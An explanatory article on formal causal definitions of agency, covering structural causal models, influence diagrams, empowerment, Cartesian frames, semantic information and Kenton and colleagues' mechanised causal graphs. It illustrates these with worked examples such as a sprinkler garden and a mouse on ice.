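# Formal definitions of agency in causal terms

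## What is a causal model, and why use one to define an agent?

In economics, philosophy and AI research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. People, animals and firms are the usual examples, and some computer programs may also be agents. Formal definitions of agency in causal terms try to distinguish agents from other systems by what they can influence and whether their behaviour would change if their actions had different effects. This work is part of agent foundations, the area of AI safety research that studies what agents are. It uses the mathematics of causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. Many of the recent papers come from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, where researchers want to know which AI systems pursue goals because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous.

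Suppose a rock rolls into a water pipe and happens to fit it, so that the flow drops by half. An engineer who wanted half the flow could get the same result by turning a valve. Measuring the flow would not reveal that the engineer acted for a reason and the rock did not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the rock and contrasts it with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay exactly as it is if the pipe were wider. A record of what the rock and the firm actually did would not contain this difference. Describing it requires claims about what they would do under other conditions, and causal models are a formal language for such claims.

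### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value as a function of its causes and noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four items: the noise variables, the ordinary variables, one function for each ordinary variable, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise is the only source of randomness, so once its values are fixed, the equations determine all the ordinary variables. The model's causal graph has a node for each ordinary variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y.

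Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden with a sprinkler, S, and some grass, G. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time when it is off. Two equations are enough to produce these figures:

- S = on if a first noise term comes up "on", which happens with probability 0.3; otherwise S = off.
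- G = green if S = on or if it rains, where rain is a second, independent noise term with probability 0.3; otherwise G = brown.

The graph has a single arrow, S → G.

An intervention changes the system from outside. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(S = on), somebody has opened the tap, and the first noise term no longer has any effect. A soft intervention replaces the equation for X with another that may still depend on X's causes. Replanting the lawn with a hardier grass is a soft intervention on G because the grass still responds to water, but by a different rule.

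Interventions also give the arrows their meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X can change Y while other interventions hold all the remaining variables fixed at some set of values. In Pearl's framework, according to the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process of a suitably external kind, with no essential connection to human action. For example, a coin flip that assigns a patient to a drug or a placebo can serve as an intervention. A definition of agency therefore need not be circular just because it relies on interventions.

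The garden example shows why correlations alone cannot replace interventions. The probability of green grass is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the probability that the sprinkler is on given green grass is 0.30 / 0.51, or about 59%. In a hypothetical second garden, the causation runs the other way. The grass is green 51% of the time for reasons unrelated to the sprinkler, and a device turns the sprinkler on about 59% of the time when the grass is green and never when it is brown. Every combination of sprinkler and grass has the same probability in both gardens, so observation alone cannot distinguish them, but an intervention can.

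| Probability | Sprinkler causes greenness | Greenness causes sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is green, having seen the sprinkler on | 100% | 100% |
| Grass is green, having turned the sprinkler on | 100% | 51% |
| Sprinkler is on, having seen green grass | 59% | 59% |
| Sprinkler is on, having painted the grass green | 30% | 59% |

Statistics can sometimes narrow the choice of graph. If X and Z are independent of each other but become dependent once Y is known, and there are no hidden common causes, then under standard assumptions only one graph fits, X → Y ← Z. If X and Z are instead dependent, and become independent once Y is known, three graphs fit equally well: the chain from X to Z, the chain from Z to X, and the graph in which Y causes both. Knowing which variables come earlier in time also helps. In general, though, several causal structures fit the same probabilities.

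Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what one can predict from an observation, intervention covers what would follow from a change, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reviews these levels before extending them to games. As an example of a counterfactual, suppose someone sees a running sprinkler on a green lawn and asks whether the lawn would still be green if the sprinkler had been off. To calculate the answer, one first updates the noise on the evidence. The sprinkler alone would have turned the grass green, so the chance of rain stays at 30%. One then sets S to off and solves the equations again, which gives green grass with probability 30%. In a garden where the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, the same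 observation would rule out rain, and the probability would be zero. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* treats such comparisons as the key to defining intent and harm, among other things.

### Influence diagrams

The garden example has no agent so far. To add one, researchers use an influence diagram, a graph with three types of variable. A decision node is a variable that an agent controls, a utility node is one that the agent values for its own sake, and a chance node is any other variable. By convention, decision nodes are squares or rectangles, utility nodes are diamonds and chance nodes are round. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before acting. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites Howard and Matheson's 1984 work for these diagrams. The arrows in influence diagrams did not always stand for causes, but in a causal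 influence diagram they do. A game graph is the version for any number of agents, with colours to show which decisions and utilities belong to each agent.

Now suppose the sprinkler belongs to Mr Jones, who likes green grass. Rain becomes a chance node, the sprinkler becomes a decision node, and the grass becomes a utility node, worth 1 if green and 0 if brown. Mr Jones can see the weather before deciding, so there is an arrow from rain to the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both affect the grass, so each has an arrow to it. The decision node has no equation until Mr Jones supplies one by choosing a policy, which is a rule that turns what he observes into an action. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can calculate probabilities and apply interventions as before.

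The expected utility of a policy π is the average total utility that results from following it:

V(π) = E[sum of the utility variables | π]

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and under policy π Mr Jones turns the sprinkler on with probability a on dry days. Then V(π) = 0.3 + 0.7a, which is highest when a = 1. The grass gets wet on rainy days whatever he does, so several policies are optimal.

Influence diagrams were originally meant to help people make decisions, and someone making a decision knows which node is their own choice. Everitt and colleagues instead use the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do when trained to maximise an objective, and whether, for instance, a system that recommends posts has an incentive to change its users' opinions. The labels matter much more in this use, because the modeller looks at the system from outside and declares which variables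 are decisions and which are utilities.

Such a declaration may have little basis. A rain sensor wired to a valve could replace Mr Jones, running the sprinkler on dry days and leaving it off on wet ones. If Mr Jones follows the same rule, then once his policy is filled in, the models of the two gardens have the same equations for rain, sprinkler and grass, and so predict the same results for every intervention on those three variables. The only difference on paper is that the modeller drew a square in one and a circle in the other. Kenton and colleagues complain that the causal model of an agent is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification", and that mistakes at this stage carry over into the safety analysis. A causal definition of agency is meant to supply that justification by stating what must be true of a system before a modeller is entitled to draw the square.

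### Feedback and the intentional stance

Attempts to say what makes behaviour goal-directed are much older than influence diagrams. One line of them goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The essay's model of purpose is the target-seeking torpedo, which uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is and corrects itself. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock, by contrast, was designed for a purpose, but its movement does not tend towards any final state.

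The rock fits this account poorly because it supplies no energy of its own and receives no signals about the flow. But the definition is looser than the torpedo example suggests. Behaviour counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded was vague. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that their definition of behaviour was also loose, because a motionless object would count as behaving if the things around it moved. Rosenblueth and colleagues also wanted to study purpose without considering causality. Later causal definitions keep their idea of behaviour that adjusts towards a goal but no longer avoid causality.

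The philosopher Daniel Dennett centred his account on interpretation. One can predict a chess computer from its physics or its program, but its human opponent usually does better to ask what a rational player would do in its position. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) called this third strategy the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set out its steps. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and purpose, works out which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett counts anything as a genuine believer if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He considered the objection that a lectern behaves just like a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. He answered that the stance adds no predictive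 power in this case, and the same answer applies to the rock in the pipe. He also insisted that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, although anyone is free to adopt it or not.

Kenton and colleagues say that their proposal can be read either as a rival to the intentional stance and the cybernetic view or as a more exact version of them. The second reading seems fair for Dennett's intentional stance. He gives a good reason not to count the lectern as an agent, but checking whether rational-agent predictions are useful does not show which nodes in a causal graph to mark as decisions and which as utilities.

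### What a definition has to do

The definition should classify the clear cases correctly, counting the engineer as an agent but not the rock, however well the rock happens to fit. Thermostats and bacteria are less clear, and a good definition could reasonably classify them in ways we don't expect.

Someone should also be able to apply the definition without already knowing whether the system is an agent. The standard account in economics and decision theory, that an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective, is useful once we know who is deciding and what they want, but it gives little help in finding out. Causal models look promising because their arrows already have an experimental meaning. If the presence of certain arrows determined whether a variable was a decision, an experimenter could intervene on the system, see which arrows were there, and label the variables accordingly.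 Kenton and colleagues propose a definition of this type, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

The experimenter would still have to choose some variables to start from, and whether something counts as an agent can depend on that choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

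## Is influence over the world enough to make an agent?

The simplest causal account of agency is that a system is an agent to the extent that its outputs control what happens. An experimenter can measure this control by intervening on the system's output. The engineer counts as an agent because turning the valve changes the flow. The rock in the pipe also changes the flow, which counts against this account. Researchers have worked out several careful versions of the idea, and some handle cases like the rock better than others.

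### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence that they named empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the world is the line. Imagine someone who sees only the later state and tries to work out what the agent did. Empowerment is the average number of bits they would learn about the agent's actions if the agent chose them to be as informative as possible:

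empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is an action or a sequence of actions, S is the later state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, which equals log2(n) when n outcomes are equally likely. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Salge and colleagues require A to be set by intervention, so correlation alone between A and S does not count.

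A standard example of empowerment is a walker on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In the open, the five actions lead to five different cells. If the walker picks each action equally often, an observer starts with log2(5) bits of uncertainty about the final cell and has none left after learning the action, so empowerment is log2(5), or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so the walker can reach only three cells and empowerment falls to log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. To reach that figure, the walker has to end up in each cell a third of the time. Picking the five actions equally often would leave it in the corner three times out of five and convey only 1.37 bits. With two steps, the walker can reach 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

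The colour of Mr Jones's grass depends on both his sprinkler and the weather. On a dry day, his choice to run the sprinkler or not determines the colour, so his empowerment is 1 bit. On a rainy day, the grass is green whatever he does, so his empowerment is 0 bits. If it rains on 30% of days, his empowerment averages 0.7 bits when he can see the weather. If he can't see it, his empowerment is only about 0.5 bits, because rain could also have made the grass green. According to Salge and colleagues, knowing more about the state of the world never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

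These figures don't depend on what Mr Jones actually does. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, including ways he would never use, so he would have the same empowerment if he hated green grass or never acted. The rain sensor wired to the valve would also have this empowerment if the modeller counts the valve's setting as the sensor's action. Empowerment therefore doesn't help decide when to draw a decision node.

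The result also depends on which later state the modeller measures. According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), influence adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can observe it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice an explicit model setting, a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

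### What an agent can ensure

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has but doesn't show which outcomes the agent can bring about. For that, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results from the two together. Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·), in which A is the set of options, E is the set of environments, and the function · assigns a world to every pair. One of Garrabrant's examples is a person who sees the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella:

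| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never take it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An outcome is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which the person has an umbrella. Three definitions follow:

- The agent can ensure an outcome if at least one row lies entirely inside it.
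- The agent can prevent an outcome if at least one row lies entirely outside it.
- The agent controls an outcome if it can both ensure it and prevent it.

The person in the table controls whether they have an umbrella. They also control whether they have one exactly when it rains, because they see the weather before choosing. Without seeing it, they would have only the options in the first two rows and would lose this second kind of control. They can prevent being caught in the rain without an umbrella, but they cannot ensure that this happens, because they cannot make it rain.

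By a similar definition, an agent can observe whether an outcome holds if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the outcome holds and the second when it doesn't. Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe an outcome it controls, as long as there is at least one possible environment. If an agent could, it would have an option that makes the outcome false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is a contradiction.

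These definitions are strict because they involve no probabilities. Garrabrant adds a third column to the table, for a meteor that strikes before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the person can't prevent any outcome that includes it or ensure any outcome that leaves it out, and therefore controls nothing. Empowerment would hardly change, since a meteor with a probability of one in a thousand would only reduce the value of choosing whether to take an umbrella from 1 bit to 0.999. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deals with the problem by describing the person as having control on the assumption that there is no meteor.

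The larger difficulty is that a Cartesian frame treats the agent and the environment alike. Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid Cartesian frame, in which the weather is the agent, has rain and sun as its options, and controls whether it rains. Garrabrant points out this symmetry and does not regard it as a fault. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) assumes that an agent can choose freely from a set of actions and studies what follows. The theory describes the options of something a modeller has already decided to treat as making choices.

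### Information that a system needs to survive

Both approaches look only at the effects a system has on the world. An engineer, unlike a rock, also gets information from the world and uses it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, base a test on this difference. They scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system then survives less well. If it does, some of those correlations were helping to keep it in existence. They call the information that helps a system in this way semantic information.

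If someone moved rocks at random between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year. If someone moved hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, the hurricanes would be about as strong an hour later as if they had stayed put. But if someone moved birds that have hidden food and remember where it is to random forests, the birds would be more likely to die within a year, because their memories would no longer match where the food is.

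Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by the entropy of the system's state after a chosen time. A body is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, so a system whose state has become very uncertain has probably died or fallen apart. The value of the information is how much scrambling it raises this entropy. This value can be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

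Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. In one simulation, food lies in one of five places and an agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge is log2(5), or 2.32 bits, of information. But the agent can eat food up to one place away, so it doesn't need to tell the three central places apart. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the agent survives just as well with this coarser information. Its semantic information is therefore 1.37 bits, about 60% of the total.

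This test classifies the rock and the hurricane correctly, which improves on measuring influence alone, but its emphasis on survival is a weakness. A chess computer uses information about the board very well, but scrambling that information would only make it lose the game, without harming the machine. By this measure, it therefore has almost no semantic information about the board. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses what counts as survival. They defend the focus on survival by arguing that a system must continue to exist to achieve nearly any other goal over time, and that their measure applies to every physical system, whereas a utility function usually fits one situation. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* replaces survival with success at a set task. It discusses artificial cells that are not alive but release a toxin against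 cancer cells in response to chemical signals. The chess computer would pass such a test, but only because someone had already specified its goal.

*First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023), a lecture comparing definitions of agents, lists two limitations of semantic information: it does not settle on a specific goal, and it assumes that we already know which system is the agent. According to *What does it mean to be an agent?*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose to address the second limitation by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information and counting the systems found this way as agents. This would make the method much less dependent on the observer, but it would still find only agents whose information is relevant to what the observer has chosen to count as survival.

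### Matched noise and the schedule trap

Another way to improve on influence as a criterion for agency is to check where an action comes from. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained small neural networks to predict a signal with several channels, one of which also responded to the network's output. In a control version, Ye replaced the output with random noise that had the same mean and variance and changed at the same pace. This design is useful for research on agency because it keeps the amount of influence roughly fixed while varying whether that influence depends on the network's internal state.

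Ye then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The network that had produced its own actions recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the control. In another experiment, Ye trained both networks to represent whether they were currently acting. The first reached 95.3% accuracy and the control 91.9%. Once the extra training signal was gone, the first network still scored 94.9%, while the control fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own activity only when it is useful for prediction. This conclusion is too strong, because Ye had frozen the networks' weights for this test. Neither network could have unlearned anything, so the control's score must have fallen for some other reason, perhaps because what it had learned didn't carry over to new data. Ye also ran most of the experiments with only one random seed.

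The same paper proposes a measure called agency gain:

agency gain = error when predicting without knowing the action − error when predicting with it

If a system's actions affect what it observes, knowing them should improve its predictions. This improvement is the agency gain, and Ye's results show that it has little to do with purpose. Knowing the actions removed 98.8% of the prediction error when they were random, but 80.7% when the network chose them by a learned policy. When Ye trained a network directly to increase its agency gain, it settled on an almost constant action. The predictor without access to the action could learn to predict it, so the gain disappeared. An engineer who deliberately held a valve half open all day would have no agency gain either.

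Ye also intervenes by feeding the predictor a zero in place of the true action. This multiplied the predictor's error by about 17 for the learned policy and left it almost unchanged in the earlier, random phase. But Ye explains that the untrained network was producing actions close to zero during that test, so replacing them with zero made little difference.

Another mistake is to credit a system with influence that belongs to something else. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) demonstrates this with a toy system in which an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment if the modeller wrongly labels the schedule as the agent's action, but has none if the modeller treats the schedule as part of the surroundings. Tsiokos also shows that a system that moves around but has only one available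 action has zero empowerment, however many steps ahead one looks.

Suppose that the water company runs Mr Jones's sprinkler on a timer and the tap in his garden is connected to nothing. An experimenter who mistook the timer for Mr Jones's action wouldn't discover the mistake by changing the timer, because the timer does affect the grass. Avoiding the mistake requires knowing which variables belong to Mr Jones, and no measure of influence can show that. Tsiokos acknowledges that the simulations assume the agent's set of actions rather than discover it. Drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment is a separate problem, which some researchers approach with statistical boundaries called Markov blankets.

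### Storms and paralysed planners

A hurricane has a lot of influence over the world but no goals. Suppose we treat its path as its action and distinguish 16 patterns of damage along a coast, each of which some path would reliably produce. Its empowerment is then 4 bits, well above the grid walker's. Requiring the system to sense its effects doesn't rule out the hurricane, because its path determines how warm the water beneath it is, which changes its strength, and a modeller could treat that strength as a sensor reading.

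A hurricane doesn't choose its path, but an influence measure can't establish that. Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment on the assumption that whatever selects an action is free to select any available action, and Cartesian frames rest on a similar assumption. This seems reasonable for Mr Jones but not for a hurricane. Yet the laws of physics determine a chess computer's moves about as firmly as they determine the weather, and many people would still say that the computer chooses its moves. We need a rule for when to treat an output as a choice, and that rule would be most of the definition of an agent.

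Suppose a completely paralysed person wants to be nearer the window and is working out how to get there. They have a goal and a plan but no influence on the room, so their empowerment over it is zero. Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent, from this perspective, to the agent's death. In a Cartesian frame for the room, the same person has only one option. The definition of observation then oddly implies that they can observe everything, because someone with one option trivially carries out every conditional policy.

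Counting the person's thoughts as outcomes would restore their influence, but then the winds inside a hurricane would have to count as well. One could also accept that the person has lost their agency, since people do speak of illness this way. That describes the person's power fairly, but it is a poor guide to their behaviour. A nurse who offered them a device controlled by eye movements could reasonably expect a request to move the bed, because of what the person wants.

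Tsiokos accepts that a system with high empowerment may be aimless and that a strongly goal-directed system may have very little empowerment. The definition by Kenton and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns how a system would adapt, not how much influence it has.

### What influence measures are good for

Influence measures work better when we already know who the agent is and want to know what it can do. Salge and colleagues present one such measure, empowerment, mainly as a motive for animals and robots. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be free than in prison. Similarly, a machine that seeks states of high empowerment keeps its options open without needing a specific task. Researchers have used this motive to balance poles and to find central positions in mazes. It works badly when the designer wants a state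 that offers few options, because the machine will avoid that state. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often have to approximate it.

Cartesian frames are useful for comparing sets of options. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the highway, which is always worth 5 to her, or a seaside road, which is worth 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. They define a formal relation between frames under which the driver with three roads is at least as powerful as the driver with two. Here, the new road raises the value she can guarantee from 5 to 6.

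*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) divides empowerment by energy use to measure how much control a system gets per joule. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to a person who shares an environment with a robot. The channel runs from the person's actions to the states that follow, and the robot's behaviour is treated as part of the environment. The person can adjust each action to what they have seen so far. The score describes how much influence the person could have from a given state, without predicting what they will do. If the robot locked the person in a room, the score would fall even if the person had no plans to leave.

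## What does it mean to say that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. This definition builds on the idea that agents act for reasons. An agent takes an action because it expects the action to bring about something it wants, so it would probably do something else if the action had a different result. A hurricane doesn't meet this condition. If every house on the coast were twice as strong, the hurricane would do less damage but would follow the same path. An engineer, by contrast, would turn a valve the other way if she knew it worked in reverse.

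The engineer has to know about the change, because an engineer who didn't know would turn the valve as usual and still be an agent. An agent can also change its action without changing its policy. For example, Mr Jones follows a single policy when he runs his sprinkler on dry days and leaves it off on wet ones. To deal with both points, Kenton and colleagues represent policies as variables that an experimenter can observe and change.

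### Mechanism variables

In an ordinary structural causal model, the equations are fixed. Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's policy. The mechanism variable for the grass is how it responds to water, which depends on its species. Rain has no causes in the model, so its mechanism variable is the probability of rain.

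A mechanised causal graph shows all these variables together. Arrows between ordinary variables work as before, and each mechanism variable has an arrow to the ordinary variable it governs. More importantly, mechanism variables can also have arrows to each other. Dawid drew similar graphs in 2002 but did not study such links. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph for Mr Jones, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the grass to his policy, because he might water less if someone planted a grass that needed less water.

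These arrows separate Mr Jones from the rain sensor, which interventions on rain, sprinkler and grass could not do. Suppose someone replants both lawns with a desert species that stays green in dry weather and turns brown if the sprinkler runs. Mr Jones would stop using the sprinkler once he noticed, while the sensor would go on running it. His graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the grass to that of the sprinkler, and the sensor's graph does not. (The sensor's designer might have wired it differently for the new lawn, so the verdict on such devices depends on whether the designer counts as part of the system.)

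An agent's response to an intervention also depends on whether it learns of the intervention before choosing its decision rule. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that decides whether to hire the worker. The firm can see whether the worker went but not whether the worker is lazy. Suppose somebody forces the worker to go. If the firm has already settled its hiring rule, it treats the degree like any other. If the firm knows in advance that the worker has no choice, it can't infer anything about laziness from the degree, and it may choose a different rule.

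Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and pre-policy if the agents know about it when they choose. In a mechanised causal graph, a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable and a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions.

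### A mouse on ice

The main example that Kenton and colleagues use is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there:

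P(cheese | chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | chooses left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. Moving the cheese, or reversing the effect of the ice, makes left the better choice, and doing both makes right better again:

| Ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
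| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If p is the probability in the first column and q the probability in the second, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The better choice flips whenever exactly one of p and q crosses 0.5.

Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same three squares again and again, so that it can learn from experience where the cheese tends to be. To intervene on the mechanism of the cheese, the experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 and keeps it there for many runs. The mouse learns to go left and again gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter instead changes q for a single run, after the mouse has formed its habit, the mouse goes right as usual and has only a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Only the lasting change tests whether the mouse adapts.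 The experimenter measures the policy by watching many runs after the mouse has stopped learning, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

The mechanised causal graph for the mouse has these arrows:

- Among ordinary variables: choice → position → getting the cheese.
- From mechanism variables to the variables they govern: policy → choice, slip probability → position, and cheese placement → getting the cheese.
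- Among mechanism variables: slip probability → policy, and cheese placement → policy.

An arrow into the policy requires only that some change to the other mechanism would alter the policy while everything else stays fixed, but a small change may not be enough. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. An experimenter who tried only changes of this size would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't respond to where the cheese is.

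*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires, among other things, that an agentic system change its behaviour when the relationship between its actions and their outcomes changes. It mentions advanced robotic grippers that adjust their policy when part of the hardware becomes less responsive to commands, much as the mouse adjusts to the ice.

### What the mouse values and what it uses

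The slip probability and the cheese placement both affect the mouse's policy, but the mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. Similarly, most people would stop caring about their wages if money bought nothing, though a miser might still care. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an experiment that cuts some of the arrows between ordinary variables. The experimenter cuts a variable off from its causes by changing its mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on them, in a way the agent can learn about.

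They call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter cuts W off from everything it directly affects.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter cuts V off from everything it directly affects.

Setting q to 0.5 cuts the link from the mouse's position to the cheese, because the cheese is then equally likely to be on either side. The mouse has a 50% chance of getting the cheese whatever it does, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The arrow from slip probability to policy therefore fails the first condition, which shows that position is only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no link to cut, and the arrow from cheese placement to policy passes.

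Setting p to 0.5 cuts the link from the mouse's choice to its position. The mouse slides left or right at random, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its policy. The arrow from cheese placement to policy disappears, as the second condition requires, so it is terminal. Kenton and colleagues label the mouse's choice a decision node because a terminal arrow enters its mechanism. They label getting the cheese a utility node because a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Their algorithms for finding agents are based on these two rules.

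The second condition rules out responses that don't depend on their consequences. Suppose the smell of cheese lingers where the cheese usually lies, and the mouse has a reflex that turns it towards the smell. Its policy would respond to the cheese placement, but it would do so even if the mouse's choices had no effect on where it ended up. The mouse's choice would therefore not count as a decision aimed at the cheese, even if the reflex was usually useful.

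A real mouse might make the test harder to interpret, because when its choice of direction makes no difference, its habit might change for no reason. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always breaks ties in the same way, so it changes its policy only when it has a reason to.

Their arrows also do not show whether the mouse wants the cheese. A mouse that hated cheese would go left when the cheese was usually on the right and switch sides when the cheese moved, which would produce the same graph. To tell this mouse from one that likes cheese, the experimenter has to look at which way the policy changes.

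Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a mechanism variable as an agent, relative to a given utility function, if its response to every setting of the other mechanisms is rational given that function. In the simplest version, a rational response is one that maximises expected utility. This makes everything an agent, including the rock in the pipe, because any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Like Kenton and colleagues' definition, theirs then requires adaptation, but it is stricter because the adaptation must be rational in every setting. A mouse whose only goal was to get the cheese would not strictly qualify if it responded to most changes in the ice but misjudged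 a few.

Jørgensen and colleagues also drop utility nodes from the graph. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible to exist and another wants as few as possible. If each had its own utility node, the two nodes would be linked logically, not causally, since both are functions of the number of bicycles. Jørgensen and colleagues keep the number of bicycles as an ordinary variable and attach a utility function to each agent.

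### Arrows that run against the order of events

The mouse chooses, then moves, then eats, and the arrows between the ordinary variables follow that order. The arrows between mechanism variables run the other way, from the cheese and the ice to the policy. MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality", but no signal travels back in time, because the usual place of the cheese is a fact about many runs and the mouse learned it from earlier ones.

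Kenton and colleagues show how such an arrow arises with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward:

1. They draw two rounds, each with a choice that affects a reward. The policy in round 2 depends on the choice and the reward in round 1. Every arrow so far runs forwards in time.
2. They remove the choice and the reward of round 1 from the graph. The reward mechanism of round 1 used to affect the policy of round 2 by way of the reward, so it now has a direct arrow to that policy.
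3. They merge the two reward mechanisms into a single variable, and do the same with the two policies. Observing the merged policy means observing the one in round 2, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds.

Merging the rounds gives a single-round graph with an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. The arrow seems to run backwards only because the merged graph no longer distinguishes between rounds.

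This derivation also helps to answer an objection from Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives*. Commenting on a summary by Kenton and colleagues, he argued that the definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that physical systems are not already divided this way. He asked, for instance, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objective answers. Tom Everitt, who helped propose the definition, replied that in a repeated game the division follows naturally from the ordinary variables.

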